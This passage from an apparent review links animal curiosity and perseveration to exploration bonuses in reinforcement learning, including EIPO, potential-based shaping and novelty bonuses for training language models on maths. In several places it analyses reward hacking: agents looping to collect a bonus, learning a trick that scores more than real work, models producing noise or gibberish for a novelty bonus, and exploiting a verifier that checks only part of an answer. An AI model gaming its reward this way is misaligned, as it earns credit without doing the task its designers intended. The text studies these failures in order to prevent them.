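A larger bonus does little for the actor-critic agent. The bonus is part of the reward, so the agent receives it only after choosing the circle, and no value of β can shorten the first wait of about 1,000 trials. Even if the bonus doubled the reward for every choice of the circle, the agent would still need about 3,000 trials to recover. A rule that made the agent choose at random on one trial in ten would cut this to about 500 without a bonus, but an agent that had settled on the right option would lose 5 per cent of its reward for as long as the rule applied.

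An agent that adds the bonus to its estimates before it chooses can do better, because the bonus then attracts it to options it hasn't just tried. Take the sticky agent with κ = 0.5 and a bonus of β/√n. As it keeps choosing the triangle, the triangle's value and bonus both shrink towards zero. It will eventually switch if the circle's bonus is greater than 0.5, which requires

β > 0.5√n

where n is the number of times it has already chosen the circle. If it tried the circle 20 times while learning the original rule, β must be above 2.2. After several reversals, when it has chosen the circle 800 times, β must be above 14.1. The circle isn't new by then, so a drive towards novelty gives the agent little reason to try it. By the earlier calculation, a β of 14.1 would also keep the agent at any new, worthless object for about 200 visits when it could be earning 1 per step.

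A larger β doesn't solve detachment either. It raises the bonus at every unexplored frontier by the same factor, and the agent still has to find its way back to the frontier it lost.

When a visible object captures behaviour, a larger bonus could make the problem worse. New lines that had nothing to do with the reward distracted the serotonin-depleted marmosets, and an agent with a high β gets extra reward for responding to new lines. Similarly, greater interest in the spectacles would be unlikely to have helped Lhermitte's patients.

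The animal evidence also counts against the idea that perseveration generally comes from too little curiosity. Serotonin-depleted marmosets learned about unfamiliar pictures normally and weren't avoiding the alternative. Rats without the dopamine transporter ran around new places more than normal rats did, yet some still perseverated. Their running may not have been curiosity, but these rats show that an animal can be both highly active in new surroundings and rigid in its choices.

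A bonus is still the right remedy for an agent that has never tried the alternative, such as the ones that kept to safe squares. But some of Belskaya's rats entered both arms of the maze, so they sometimes found the food, and they still didn't learn to go back to it.

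## Setting the weight of exploration against the task

A larger exploration bonus helps an agent that has never tried a better option and distracts one that is already doing well. The same agent may be in each position at different times, so a β that is right at the start of training can be wrong by the end. Animals don't seem to use a fixed weight. Their interest in new things changes with age, with hunger and with how long they have left to use what they learn.

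### Old mice, hungry mice and short games

In *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline*, Shan, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave young and old mice 20 minutes with an unfamiliar mouse or object. The young mice investigated it a lot in the first minute or two, then settled at a low, steady rate. The old mice investigated much less at the start but ended at about the same rate. So the old mice had lost the extra interest that novelty brings, rather than simply being less active.

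The researchers then recorded dopamine neurons in brain slices. In one of the two main areas that contain these neurons, 7 of 27 from old mice didn't fire at all, compared with 1 of 20 from young mice. On average, neurons from old mice fired more slowly in both areas. To test whether firing rate affected exploration, the researchers gave the neurons an artificial receptor that let a drug slow them down in young mice or speed them up in old ones. Slowing the neurons made young mice investigate new things less, and speeding them up made old mice investigate them more. Both effects seemed smaller than the difference between young and old mice, so dopamine probably explains only part of the decline.

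Slowing the neurons resembled lowering β because it reduced the young mice's interest in a new object without changing how quickly that interest faded relative to its peak. But fear may also have played a part. Untreated old mice briefly avoided a new object after the first minute, while old mice with faster neurons didn't and also spent more time in the exposed centre of an empty arena.

There is a good reason for an animal with less time ahead of it to explore less. Suppose a familiar food gives 0.5 per meal, and an untried food has a 10 per cent chance of giving 1 at every meal and otherwise gives nothing. With N meals left, sticking to the familiar food gives 0.5N. Trying the new food once, and then eating whichever is better, gives on average

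0.1 + 0.55(N − 1)

This is higher only if N is more than 9. Lidayan and colleagues make the same point with the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed and must decide whether to crawl to a nearby bush. The bush has better food in only one area out of ten. Crawling there uses energy and delays the next meal, so the caterpillar should go only if it gives enough weight to later meals.

People consider how much time they have left when deciding whether to explore. In an experiment published in 2014, Robert Wilson and colleagues had participants choose between two slot machines after seeing more results from one than from the other. Participants tried the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. The decline in exploration in old mice fits this pattern, but the test can't show that the mice are adjusting to a shorter future. Worn-out dopamine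 neurons would produce the same behaviour, and Shan and colleagues treat the decline as a problem to correct.

The effect of need is also hard to determine. In Kamath and colleagues' study, hungry mice stayed longer near a new object, but apparently because they were less cautious rather than more curious. Hope can also prolong exploration, as it did for the people who kept searching for a better goal among random images.

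### An agent that learns its own curiosity

A designer could try to write rules for how curiosity should change over a lifetime, or let the agent learn them. Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, built an agent with two parts. One part starts from scratch in each life and learns by averaging the rewards from each action. The other is a network that learns, over 500,000 lives, which actions to encourage at each point in a life. In most of the tests, this network's input includes the agent's past actions but not its rewards, so it can't favour an action because that action has just been well rewarded. At each step, the agent is equally likely to follow either part.

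A life consisted of 100 pulls on ten slot-machine arms, whose average payouts were different in every life. The trained network first spread its encouragement over all ten arms, then gradually concentrated it on the one the agent was choosing most, so curiosity gave way to habit. The upper confidence bound, a standard formula, does the opposite by favouring arms the agent has rarely tried. As Sandbrink and colleagues explain in a shorter paper, *Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development*, the more often the agent chooses the best arm, the less likely this formula is to select it.

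The agent with the learned drive scored 87.7 on average, compared with 72.9 for an agent that used the formula and 59.9 for one that made half its choices at random. These leads are hard to judge because the paper gives a standard error of 25.9 for the 87.7, nearly as large as the bigger lead, yet reports that both leads are highly significant.

In a second test, the first arm paid about 10 per pull in every life, far more than the others. The network encouraged that arm from the first pull, and the agent scored 999.9. Sandbrink and colleagues compare this to instinct, such as innate attraction or fear. In a third test, payouts could change during a life, and the network could also see the rewards. It encouraged more exploration when changes were more frequent, but the learned drive wasn't always better than half-random choice. When the chance of a change was 10 per cent per pull, the agent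 scored 47 and half-random choice scored 20. When the chance was 50 per cent, the agent scored 12 and half-random choice scored 17.

The weight on curiosity never changed in these experiments. The network always controlled half of the choices, and it learned which actions to use them on. Sandbrink and colleagues suggest that the agent could also learn the weight.

Their design also keeps curiosity out of the agent's value estimates, which include only real rewards. An agent that learns from the sum of both rewards may go back for a bonus that has stopped, but this agent's estimates never included the bonus. Because the network influences the choice before the agent acts, it could also steer the agent away from a danger encountered in earlier lives. The disadvantage is that the drive is suited to the worlds in which it developed and may not suit others. If the best arm stopped giving rewards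 late in life, a network that had learned to encourage habit and received no information about rewards would probably keep encouraging the old choice, as in perseveration.

### One weight, two games

Most engineers choose a single β and keep it throughout training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, an agent with a bonus from random network distillation does far better than one trained on task reward alone. In *James Bond*, which researchers consider easy to explore, the same bonus makes the agent much worse. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* compared the two kinds of agent on 61 Atari games, using the β that worked best overall. The probability that a run with the bonus would beat a run without it was 0.49.

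Choosing β separately for each game helps, but the right value is hard to guess. Even in *James Bond*, an easy game that should need little curiosity, a weighted bonus larger than the task reward worked better than one much smaller than the task reward. Making the weighted bonus and the task reward about equal greatly improved the score in *James Bond* but lowered it in *Yars' Revenge*.

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, had the same difficulty in small grid mazes. In one, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With a count bonus, they chose a β of 1 for the 8 by 8 grid and 0.01 for the 16 by 16 grid, although the rules were the same.

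They mainly asked whether a bonus changes how an agent plays, as well as how much it scores. They trained agents on five maps with a count bonus, a bonus for prediction error and a bonus for acting unpredictably, then compared where each agent spent its time with where an agent trained without a bonus spent its time. Their measure, policy divergence, adds up the differences in the share of time spent on each square. It is 0 if the two agents divide their time identically and 2 if they never use the same squares. A value of 0.84 therefore means that one agent would have to move 42 per cent of its time to other squares to match the other agent.

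| Bonus | Key and door | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Unpredictable action | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Some of this difference may be due to chance. Two agents trained without a bonus would also differ from each other, and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues don't report by how much.

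A large divergence could mean better or worse play. In the empty room, the agent with the bonus for unpredictable action took a more direct route than the agent without a bonus, which sometimes made unnecessary turns. On the map with two doors, the agent with the same bonus opened the red door and then ignored the blue one, which it also had to open. With four rooms, all three bonuses lowered the average score. The agents with bonuses for prediction error or unpredictable action spent too long exploring inside rooms instead of moving between them.

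The bonuses helped most where the agent might otherwise have found nothing. On the small key-and-door map, 2 of the 10 runs without a bonus failed, while every run with a count bonus succeeded. On the large version, only agents with a count bonus learned the task, and they did so in 4 of 10 runs. A designer who removed the bonus because it distracted agents in the four rooms would lose those successes.

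### Making the task a constraint

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* proposed a way to adjust the balance during training, called extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), in 2022. It begins with a constraint. The agent should maximise the sum of task reward and weighted bonus, but only among policies that satisfy

J_task(π) = J_task(π*)

where J_task is the task return of a policy and π* is the best possible policy for the task alone. The bonus can then decide only between policies that do the task equally well. Take the agent from the beginning, which could work for a reward of 1 per step or watch a random display. Under this constraint it must work, however large β is.

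Learning algorithms can't easily apply such a constraint directly, so EIPO uses a multiplier, m, to make task reward count for more:

r = (1 + m) r_task + β r_intrinsic

Only the ratio between the two rewards affects the agent's choices, so this is equivalent to a weight of β/(1 + m). The display attracted the agent whenever the weight was above 2. If β is 4, the agent returns to work once m is greater than 1.

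EIPO sets m by comparing two policies. The mixed policy learns from both rewards, and the task-only policy learns from task reward. After each comparison,

m ← m − η(J_task(mixed) − J_task(task-only))

where η is a small step size. If the mixed policy earns 60 and the task-only policy earns 100, the bonus is getting in the way, and m rises by 0.4 when η is 0.01. If the mixed policy earns more, m falls and curiosity counts for more. In a game like *Montezuma's Revenge*, both policies may earn nothing at first. The mixed policy then has no task return to match, and it is free to explore.

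The two policies take turns collecting experience. While the mixed policy plays, the task-only policy learns from what happens, so it can benefit from rewards that only a curious agent would have found. Then they swap roles. Switching after every update hurt performance, so the policies switched only when the current stage stopped making progress.

The first test of EIPO was in a grid with a reward at the top and objects that kept changing position in a corridor at the bottom. The objects distracted an ordinary curious agent, which did worse than an agent with no curiosity bonus. With EIPO, m fell for about the first half-million steps, then rose once the agent had found the reward. The EIPO agent did slightly better than the agent with no bonus, which may have missed the reward in some runs.

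On the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating training on task reward alone. It matched the better method in both *Montezuma's Revenge* and *James Bond*. It also had a 0.59 probability of beating a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. In most games m rose during training, but in *Carnival* it fell near the end, just as the score jumped. A schedule that always reduces curiosity over time would not have made that change.

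On the games where curiosity helps most, EIPO scored about the same on average as an ordinary bonus with rescaled task rewards. Its advantage came mainly from doing less harm on other games. When EIPO was used with a bonus for prediction error and the same settings, the gains were less consistent.

### Where the guarantee is only approximate

If an algorithm satisfied EIPO's constraint exactly, the bonus could never reduce the agent's task reward. But nobody knows the return of the best policy, so EIPO uses the current task-only policy as its benchmark. If that policy is poor, the mixed policy can match it and still be poor. Each policy also learns from the other's experience, which gives reliable estimates only while the two behave similarly. EIPO limits how far they can diverge in a single update but doesn't guarantee that they stay close.

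*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) tested EIPO on 29 simulated robot tasks in which engineers had added carefully designed rewards for things that usually help. EIPO did better than training on task reward alone, but no better than training on the engineers' rewards alone. This can happen when the comparison is too easy, since a policy that learns only from task reward is often so weak on difficult robot tasks that matching it achieves little.

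Their method, HEPO, requires the agent to do at least as well at the task as a policy trained only on the added rewards. It had a 62 per cent probability of beating that policy. They also asked twelve graduate students to write rewards for a robot arm opening a cabinet. HEPO did significantly better than ordinary training with nine of the twelve. Two students had accidentally rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where the experts' reward gives 1, HEPO averaged 0.94 and ordinary training 0.44. But there is no proof that HEPO will reach the best policy, and training two policies takes a lot of memory, which Lee and colleagues expect to be a problem for large language models.

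Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to set the weight, β, for each state. The network raises β where a large bonus tends to come before a high task return. On four of five grid maps, this made learning faster and steadier than a fixed weight. The researchers tracked the weights on two maps with doors, and on both the weights fell nearly to their minimum by the end of training.

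The method made no clear difference in a large empty room. Nguyen and Nguyen explain that the task return was almost always zero there, so the network had nothing to learn from. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' agents soon learned a similar map with no bonus, so the room may also have been too easy for a better weight to matter. A correlation also doesn't show that exploring helped. States close to the goal tend to come before high returns whatever the agent does there, so the method could increase curiosity where the agent no longer needs it.

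A designer can also avoid choosing a weight. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) trains several exploratory policies on intrinsic rewards, then uses the task rewards they find to improve a separate base policy. The base policy optimizes only task reward, so there is no curiosity bonus to remove after training.

### A bonus that the agent has to pay back

These methods adjust how much the bonus counts. Potential-based shaping changes the bonus itself, so that the agent can't profit from collecting it repeatedly.

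Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 3 each time it enters a certain room, and going in and out takes two steps. It can earn 1.5 per step by walking back and forth, which is more than the 1 per step it would get for working. Suppose instead that every place has a number, called its potential, and the bonus is the change in potential when the agent moves. If the room has a potential of 3 and the corridor outside has a potential of 0, the agent gets +3 for going in and −3 for coming out, so the loop earns nothing.

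With discounting, the bonus needs the form given earlier, γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is the potential. If γ = 0.9, entering the room gives 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. Leaving on the next step gives −3, which is worth −2.7 when discounted to the time of entry, so the total is still zero. Staying gives 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 per step. If the agent never leaves, these discounted losses add up to −2.7, which also cancels the bonus for entering.

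Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are best for the task. It can still speed up learning if the potential is higher closer to the goal, because the agent then gets a reward for moving toward the goal before it has ever reached it.

However, leaving the best policy unchanged doesn't help an agent find it. In Lee and colleagues' robot tasks, potential-based shaping did no better than task reward alone. Lidayan and colleagues tried shaping in Mountain Car, using the car's distance from the valley floor as the potential. This stopped the agent from avoiding the flag to collect more bonus but didn't help it learn, possibly because the car lost its bonus each time it rolled back to build up speed.

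Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested a related method, Generalized Reward Matching, which cancels each bonus with a later deduction and also guarantees that the best policy stays the same. On the map with two doors, it reduced the divergence caused by the bonus for unpredictable action from 0.99 to 0.55, but in the empty room it increased the divergence caused by the count bonus from 0.42 to 0.79. The guarantee applies to the best policy, which an agent may not reach in a short training run, and these runs seem to have been short. The settings in the paper work out to about 2 million steps, although the text also gives 10 and 20 million.

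### Rewarding what the agent knows

An ordinary potential can't represent novelty, because it gives each place a fixed number and a place doesn't stay new. Lidayan and colleagues solve this by making the potential depend on everything the agent has observed so far. They describe learning as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent's situation includes its knowledge as well as its location. Shen and Dayan's model of bold and timid mice uses the same idea. The bonus becomes

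γφ(h′) − φ(h)

where h is the agent's history before a step and h′ is its history after it.

For the agent with 100 levers, the potential could be the number of different levers it has tried, with γ = 0.9. After 40 levers, trying a new one gives a bonus of 0.9 × 41 − 40 = −3.1, and repeating an old one gives 0.9 × 40 − 40 = −4. Both are negative, but the new lever is better by 0.9, so the agent has a reason to explore. Once it has tried all 100, every lever gives −10 and the bonus no longer affects its choice.

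Lidayan and colleagues prove two results about reward hacking, by which they mean settling on behaviour that earns more total reward but less real reward. The first applies to systems that train a learning algorithm on many tasks, as Sandbrink and colleagues did. If the bonus has this form, the algorithm that earns the most total reward also earns the most real reward, averaged over the same range of tasks. If the bonus doesn't have this form, it leads to a worse algorithm in at least one environment.

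They tested this with the two-armed slot machines, where directly rewarding agents for pulling the first arm to pay out had sometimes trapped them on the worse arm. When the researchers instead used the number of those pulls as a potential, the agents learned faster than with no bonus and still reached the best strategy.

The second result concerns an agent learning a single task. It also requires that the potential have an upper limit and never fall during training. Such a potential eventually almost stops rising. After that, the bonus can make a policy look only slightly better than it is, so any policy that maximises the total must also be nearly the best for the task.

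The number of levers tried meets both conditions. The greatest distance the car has reached in Mountain Car also meets them. Lidayan and colleagues used a smoothed version of this distance as the potential, and the agent learned to reach the flag sooner without learning to avoid it. The car was no longer penalized for rolling back down, because its record distance stayed the same.

Prediction error fails the second condition because it can rise and fall. Lidayan and colleagues suggest instead using the best accuracy the agent's model has reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching a noisy television can't keep raising this accuracy, so the television soon stops being rewarding. The choice of potential still matters a great deal. The number of different images seen also never falls and has an upper limit, but an agent watching static wouldn't reach that limit until long after any real training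 run had ended.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* extends the guarantee to bonuses outside this form, but the proof assumes that the learning algorithm never settles on an unstable policy. A policy is unstable here if one of its actions turns out to be worse than an alternative once the agent sometimes takes that alternative. A real agent may take a long time to leave such a policy, as the actor-critic agent did when it kept choosing the triangle.

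### What these methods need that animals don't

EIPO evaluates curiosity by comparing a policy that explores for its own sake with one that doesn't. A mouse has only one life, so it can't find out how much it would have eaten if it had ignored the new object. Age and hunger are cruder guides to how much to explore, but the mouse can use them before it has found any food. EIPO can't estimate how much reward was lost to exploration until at least one of its policies has found some reward. Age, hunger and a cap on the exploration bonus don't depend on that estimate.

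Animals also re-explore things they have already learned about. When Shan and colleagues gave their mice the same object or companion for four days in a row, the young mice's interest partly recovered overnight, though less each time. A potential that never falls can't produce this recovery, because it rewards each discovery only once. Rewarding each discovery once is safe under Lidayan and colleagues' second theorem, which assumes that the task stays the same. If the rewarding lever changed after the agent had tried all 100, the bonus would give it no reason to look for the new one.

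All of these methods also rely on the designer to supply a task reward that the agent can measure. If that reward is a poor proxy for what the designer wants, they will protect the proxy. Suppose real work scores 1 per step and a trick that accomplishes nothing scores 1.5. An agent without a bonus might never find the trick. With EIPO, the curious policy may find it, and the task-only policy can then learn it from the shared experience. A mixed policy that still does real work now scores 0.5 less per step than the task-only policy, so m rises and pushes it towards the trick. Potential-based shaping wouldn't prevent this either, because the trick is the best policy for the reward the designer wrote.

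## Exploration bonuses in the training of language models

Maths problems with known answers provide an unusually clear task reward, because a program can check whether a language model's final answer is right. Training on such problems has produced much of the recent progress in these models' reasoning. This training also tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups added exploration bonuses to prevent this.

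### How training narrows a model's answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe how this fits reinforcement learning. The state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes only at the end. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO, the model answers each problem several times, and each answer gets an advantage of

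A = (r − average r)/(standard deviation of r)

where r is the answer's reward, and the average and standard deviation cover all the answers to that problem. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

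*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which training makes successful answers more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new successes and narrows further. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and each round of training raises the odds of the slightly more reliable one by a tenth. After 60 rounds, the model uses the other method about once in 300 attempts. It will rarely solve a problem that only this method can solve, so it rarely gets the reward that would make the method more likely again. Researchers call this narrowing entropy collapse, because entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The actor-critic agent that kept choosing the triangle had a similar problem.

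The loss appears when a model gets many attempts at each problem. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with GRPO. Between steps 120 and 260, the average accuracy of a single answer rose from 40.5 to 41.0 per cent, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in many attempts fell from 65.8 to 61.6 per cent. The effect was larger when they trained another model to write database queries. Its score on an unfamiliar set of databases rose from 69.0 to 74.7 per cent with one attempt, but fell from 94.6 to 82.9 per cent with 16.

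In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles, then labelled each passage of its reasoning on hard maths problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut tentative guesses by 70 per cent and decisions to abandon an approach by 80 per cent. They suggest this happened because the model's first approach to the training puzzles had usually become the right one, so trying others no longer helped. But narrower reasoning doesn't always make a model worse. After this training, the model solved 29 per cent of the maths problems in 32 attempts, compared with 23 per cent before.

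### What makes a piece of text new?

The simplest way to get more variety is to choose tokens more randomly, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that too much randomness produces nonsense. An exploration bonus needs some measure of which answers are worth exploring. Counting exact repeats doesn't provide one, because almost every long answer is unique, just as every view of a room with a running clock is.

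One option is to reward unlikely words, as measured by the surprise of each token. This takes almost no compute, but an unlikely word may be either the start of a clever new approach or a mistake.

Another option is to compare the meaning of whole answers, since different wording doesn't always mean different reasoning. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The bonus is 1 minus the answer's similarity to the closest other answer to the same problem. A reworded solution with a similarity of 0.95 to its closest match gets a bonus of 0.05, while a different approach with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.4. In the paper's comparison of three novelty measures, a small model solved 73.2 per cent of problems in 16 attempts when the bonus used embeddings, 68.2 per cent when it rewarded new four-word sequences and 67.9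 per cent when it rewarded surprise.

A third option is to look inside the model. As a network reads or writes text, its internal activity forms a list of numbers, h, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) pays a bonus of

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

where Σ summarises the internal activity for all the answers in the batch. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few of them share. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies random network distillation to internal states instead.

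Internal states can also be too coarse a measure of novelty. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried grouping answers by their internal states and counting visits to each group. Most answers landed in the same group or neighbouring ones, so the counts were little help in identifying new lines of reasoning.

In all these maths experiments, only the model's own words change. A model that acts in an outside environment over several turns can also encounter new observations. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises such a model for revisiting states, so randomness in the environment could cause a noisy TV problem. A model that only writes text faces no outside randomness, but it can produce its own by writing gibberish.

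### CDE: a cap on surprise

Dai and colleagues' method, curiosity-driven exploration (CDE), rewards an answer for its average surprise per token, B. To stop the model from earning a high reward for strange but useless text, they cap the bonus at a third of the size of the task reward:

r = r_task + β min(|r_task|/3, B)

In their analysis, the task reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With β at 1, the capped bonus raises these to at most 1.33 and −0.67. Without the cap, a wrong answer whose words each had a 1 in 1,000 chance would get a total reward of 5.9.

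Among wrong answers, the confident ones get the lowest reward, which should discourage overconfidence. In ordinary training, the model was at first more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. With the bonus, the difference lasted throughout training.

However, the cap gives less protection than it seems, because GRPO rescales the rewards afterwards. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, and seven get a reward of −0.9 while the strangest gets −0.67. The strangest then has an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single right answer among eight would get without any bonus. A tighter cap wouldn't change this, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. This pushes the model towards its oddest wrong answer on the problems it can't solve, which may help when nothing else has worked but could also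 reward nonsense.

CDE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four maths tests from 48.2 to 50.6. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent, a gain of about two of the 30 problems.

A second version of CDE trains several critics on different samples of the model's answers and gives a bonus where their reward predictions differ. With 16 critics, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6. The bonus shrank during training without any change in β, because the critics' predictions converged as similar answers recurred.

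### MERCI: counting lines of reasoning

Zhang and colleagues' method, MERCI, estimates how often the model has been in a similar state before. Each time a state comes up, the program flips 20 virtual coins, scoring heads as 1 and tails as −1, and a second network learns to predict the results from the state. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is the average of the flips it has seen for that state. After n visits, the square of this average is about 1/n, so it is 1 after the first visit and about 0.01 after the hundredth. The network makes similar predictions for similar states, so a visit to one also counts toward the others.

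MERCI adds up these estimates over an answer before taking the square root. If each of 100 steps has an uncertainty of 1, the result is 10. Taking the root at every step and then adding would give 100, and the model could get a larger bonus just by writing longer answers.

The method changes the advantage instead of the reward. If E is how far an answer's novelty exceeds the average for the same problem, in standard deviations, and never less than zero, the new advantage is

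A + βE, up to a limit of 1.5A if A is positive and 0.5A if A is negative

The bonus can raise an advantage of 1 to at most 1.5, and an advantage of −1 to at most −0.5. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, their advantages are zero and so is the limit on the bonus, so the model gets none. MERCI therefore avoids the weakness in CDE's cap, but it can't help the model explore problems the model never solves.

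With GRPO, MERCI raised the average accuracy of single maths answers from 40.5 to 42.2 per cent, and the share of problems solved in many attempts from 65.8 to 67.4 per cent. On the unfamiliar databases, it raised the 16-attempt score from 82.9 to 85.6 per cent, which reversed less than a quarter of the drop caused by training.

### A bonus only for right answers

Maniparambil and colleagues pay for novelty only when a program has verified the answer. They also measure surprise against a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so what counts as unusual doesn't shift as the model changes. The reward for a right answer is

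r = r_task + 0.1z

where z compares the answer's surprise with that of other right answers to the same puzzle, in standard deviations, and must lie between −2 and 2. The bonus can therefore add at most 0.2, and the most ordinary right answers lose up to 0.2.

Their answers are about 25,000 tokens long, most of them routine, so average surprise hardly differs between answers. The researchers use only the 100 most surprising tokens, which makes the differences about ten times as large.

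The bonus brought decisions to abandon an approach back to their earlier level, and guesses back to about 60 per cent of their earlier level. One problem asked for the smallest value of an expression. The model trained without the bonus worked out a lower bound of 480 and found that the expression couldn't equal it, but still gave 480 as the answer. The model trained with the bonus guessed that the three variables were equal, which gave 784. It then checked the guess, dropped it and found the right answer, about 482.

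On 100 olympiad-level problems, the bonus raised the share solved within 32 attempts from 29 to 36 per cent, but single-answer accuracy rose only from 2.8 to 3.2 per cent. The model with the bonus solved 16 problems that the model without it did not, and failed on 9 that the other model solved. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven nearly a quarter of the time. The reason for any improvement is also uncertain, since only 3 of the 24 successful answers to those 16 problems contained the pattern of guessing and backtracking that the researchers looked for.

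The bonus lowered average accuracy on the four kinds of puzzle used in training from 64 to 57 per cent. Accuracy fell from 79.5 to 46.0 per cent on one kind and from 57.0 to 47.0 on another, but rose from 53.5 to 66.7 and from 65.0 to 67.5 on the other two. This drive would have looked miscalibrated if the designer had wanted the model to solve puzzles, but it may have made the model better at mathematics.

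### Removing the guards

Three experiments show what can happen when a bonus loses one of its guards. The scores are the average accuracy of a single answer, in per cent:

| Method and guard | No bonus | Bonus with guard | Bonus without guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE: weight falls during training | 48.2 | 50.6 | 48.2 |
| MERCI: noise filter | 40.5 | 42.2 | 38.9 |
| ExTra: moderate weight (1 rather than 5) | 48.0 | 52.0 | 41.6 |

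With a constant bonus weight β, CDE did no better than ordinary training, and the model's entropy kept fluctuating. The best schedule kept β high early in training and then removed the bonus abruptly. Schedules that reduced β gradually gave smaller gains.

MERCI's noise filter withholds the bonus from pointless repetition, unnecessary computer code and rare characters, which a model may produce just to collect the bonus. Without the filter, the model did worse than one with no bonus, even though the cap was still in place. The designers have to list the kinds of noise in advance and adjust the list for each task, so the filter could miss a kind they didn't list.

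ExTra, like the frozen-reference method, pays only for right answers, and it still failed at a weight of 5. Such a bonus can never make a wrong answer more rewarding than a right one to the same problem, but it can make an unreliable method more rewarding than a reliable one. Suppose one method is right 90 per cent of the time and earns a novelty score of 0.1 when it is, while another is right 60 per cent of the time and earns 0.5. If a right answer is worth 1, then with β at 1 the first method averages 0.99 and the second 0.90. With β at 5, they average 1.35 and 2.10, so the model learns to use the method that fails more often. (All three ExTra scores in the table come from a system that also restarts failed problems from promising partial answers.)

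Dai and colleagues didn't test CDE without its cap, and Maniparambil and colleagues didn't try rewarding novel wrong answers, so we don't know how much either safeguard contributes.

Giving a novelty bonus only to verified answers also relies on the verifier being accurate. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to replace six digits with six pairs of digits, but the verifier checked only the last pair. With two possible digits in each position, 1,024 answers pass this check and only one is right. A novelty bonus for accepted answers would encourage the model to produce the 1,023 wrong answers too.

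Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, note that exploration bonuses need careful balancing against the task reward. Instead of measuring novelty, they train the model to get at least one right answer in K attempts. A right answer earns credit in proportion to the probability that the other K − 1 attempts all fail. With K = 8, it earns almost full credit (0.93) on a problem the model solves 1 per cent of the time, but less than 0.01 on one it solves half the time. The model isn't rewarded for strange wording, and it gains little from becoming more reliable at problems it already solves fairly often.

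### Which guards have animal counterparts?

The closest match to animal exploration is that some bonuses fade with familiarity. MERCI's bonus shrinks as similar states recur, and so does the disagreement between CDE's critics, much as a mouse loses interest in an object it has examined. CDE's surprise bonus also fades, since an answer becomes less surprising as the model learns to give it. A schedule that lowers β after a fixed number of steps cuts the bonus for new and familiar answers alike, which is more like the decline of exploration in old mice. The frozen-reference bonus does not habituate, because an answer that was unusual before training still counts as unusual however often the model gives it. However, the best maths result came after only 15 training steps, which may be too few for this to cause trouble.

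The caps in CDE and MERCI limit the exploration bonus, much as dopamine autoreceptors limit dopamine release. Unlike autoreceptors, the caps apply to each answer separately, regardless of earlier bonuses, so a model can receive the maximum bonus on every answer.

Giving a language model an exploration bonus only when it succeeds resembles animal behavior only superficially. The rats without a dopamine transporter that learned to leave unrewarded new objects alone did so from experience, and nothing in their brains withheld the appeal of novelty until food arrived. The macaques looked for new pictures even though these never brought them extra juice. An animal often has to investigate before it can know whether there is anything to gain, while a verifier can check a finished answer before the model gets any bonus.

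### Leading laboratories and lasting effects

The models in these bonus experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It is unclear whether the leading laboratories use exploration bonuses for their largest models. Yang and colleagues report that GRPO and PPO, an older actor-critic algorithm, dominate current training, but this doesn't settle the question because a designer can add a bonus to either.

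It is also unclear how long the effects of a bonus last. The researchers tested every model without a bonus, and CDE's best schedule had removed it before training ended, so some effects do outlast the bonus. Maniparambil and colleagues' model guessed and backtracked more on maths problems, although it had received the bonus only for puzzles. But it may just have kept some useful reasoning habits. None of the tests offered a model a choice between solving a problem and finding something new, so we can't tell from them whether a model had learned to seek novelty for its own sake.

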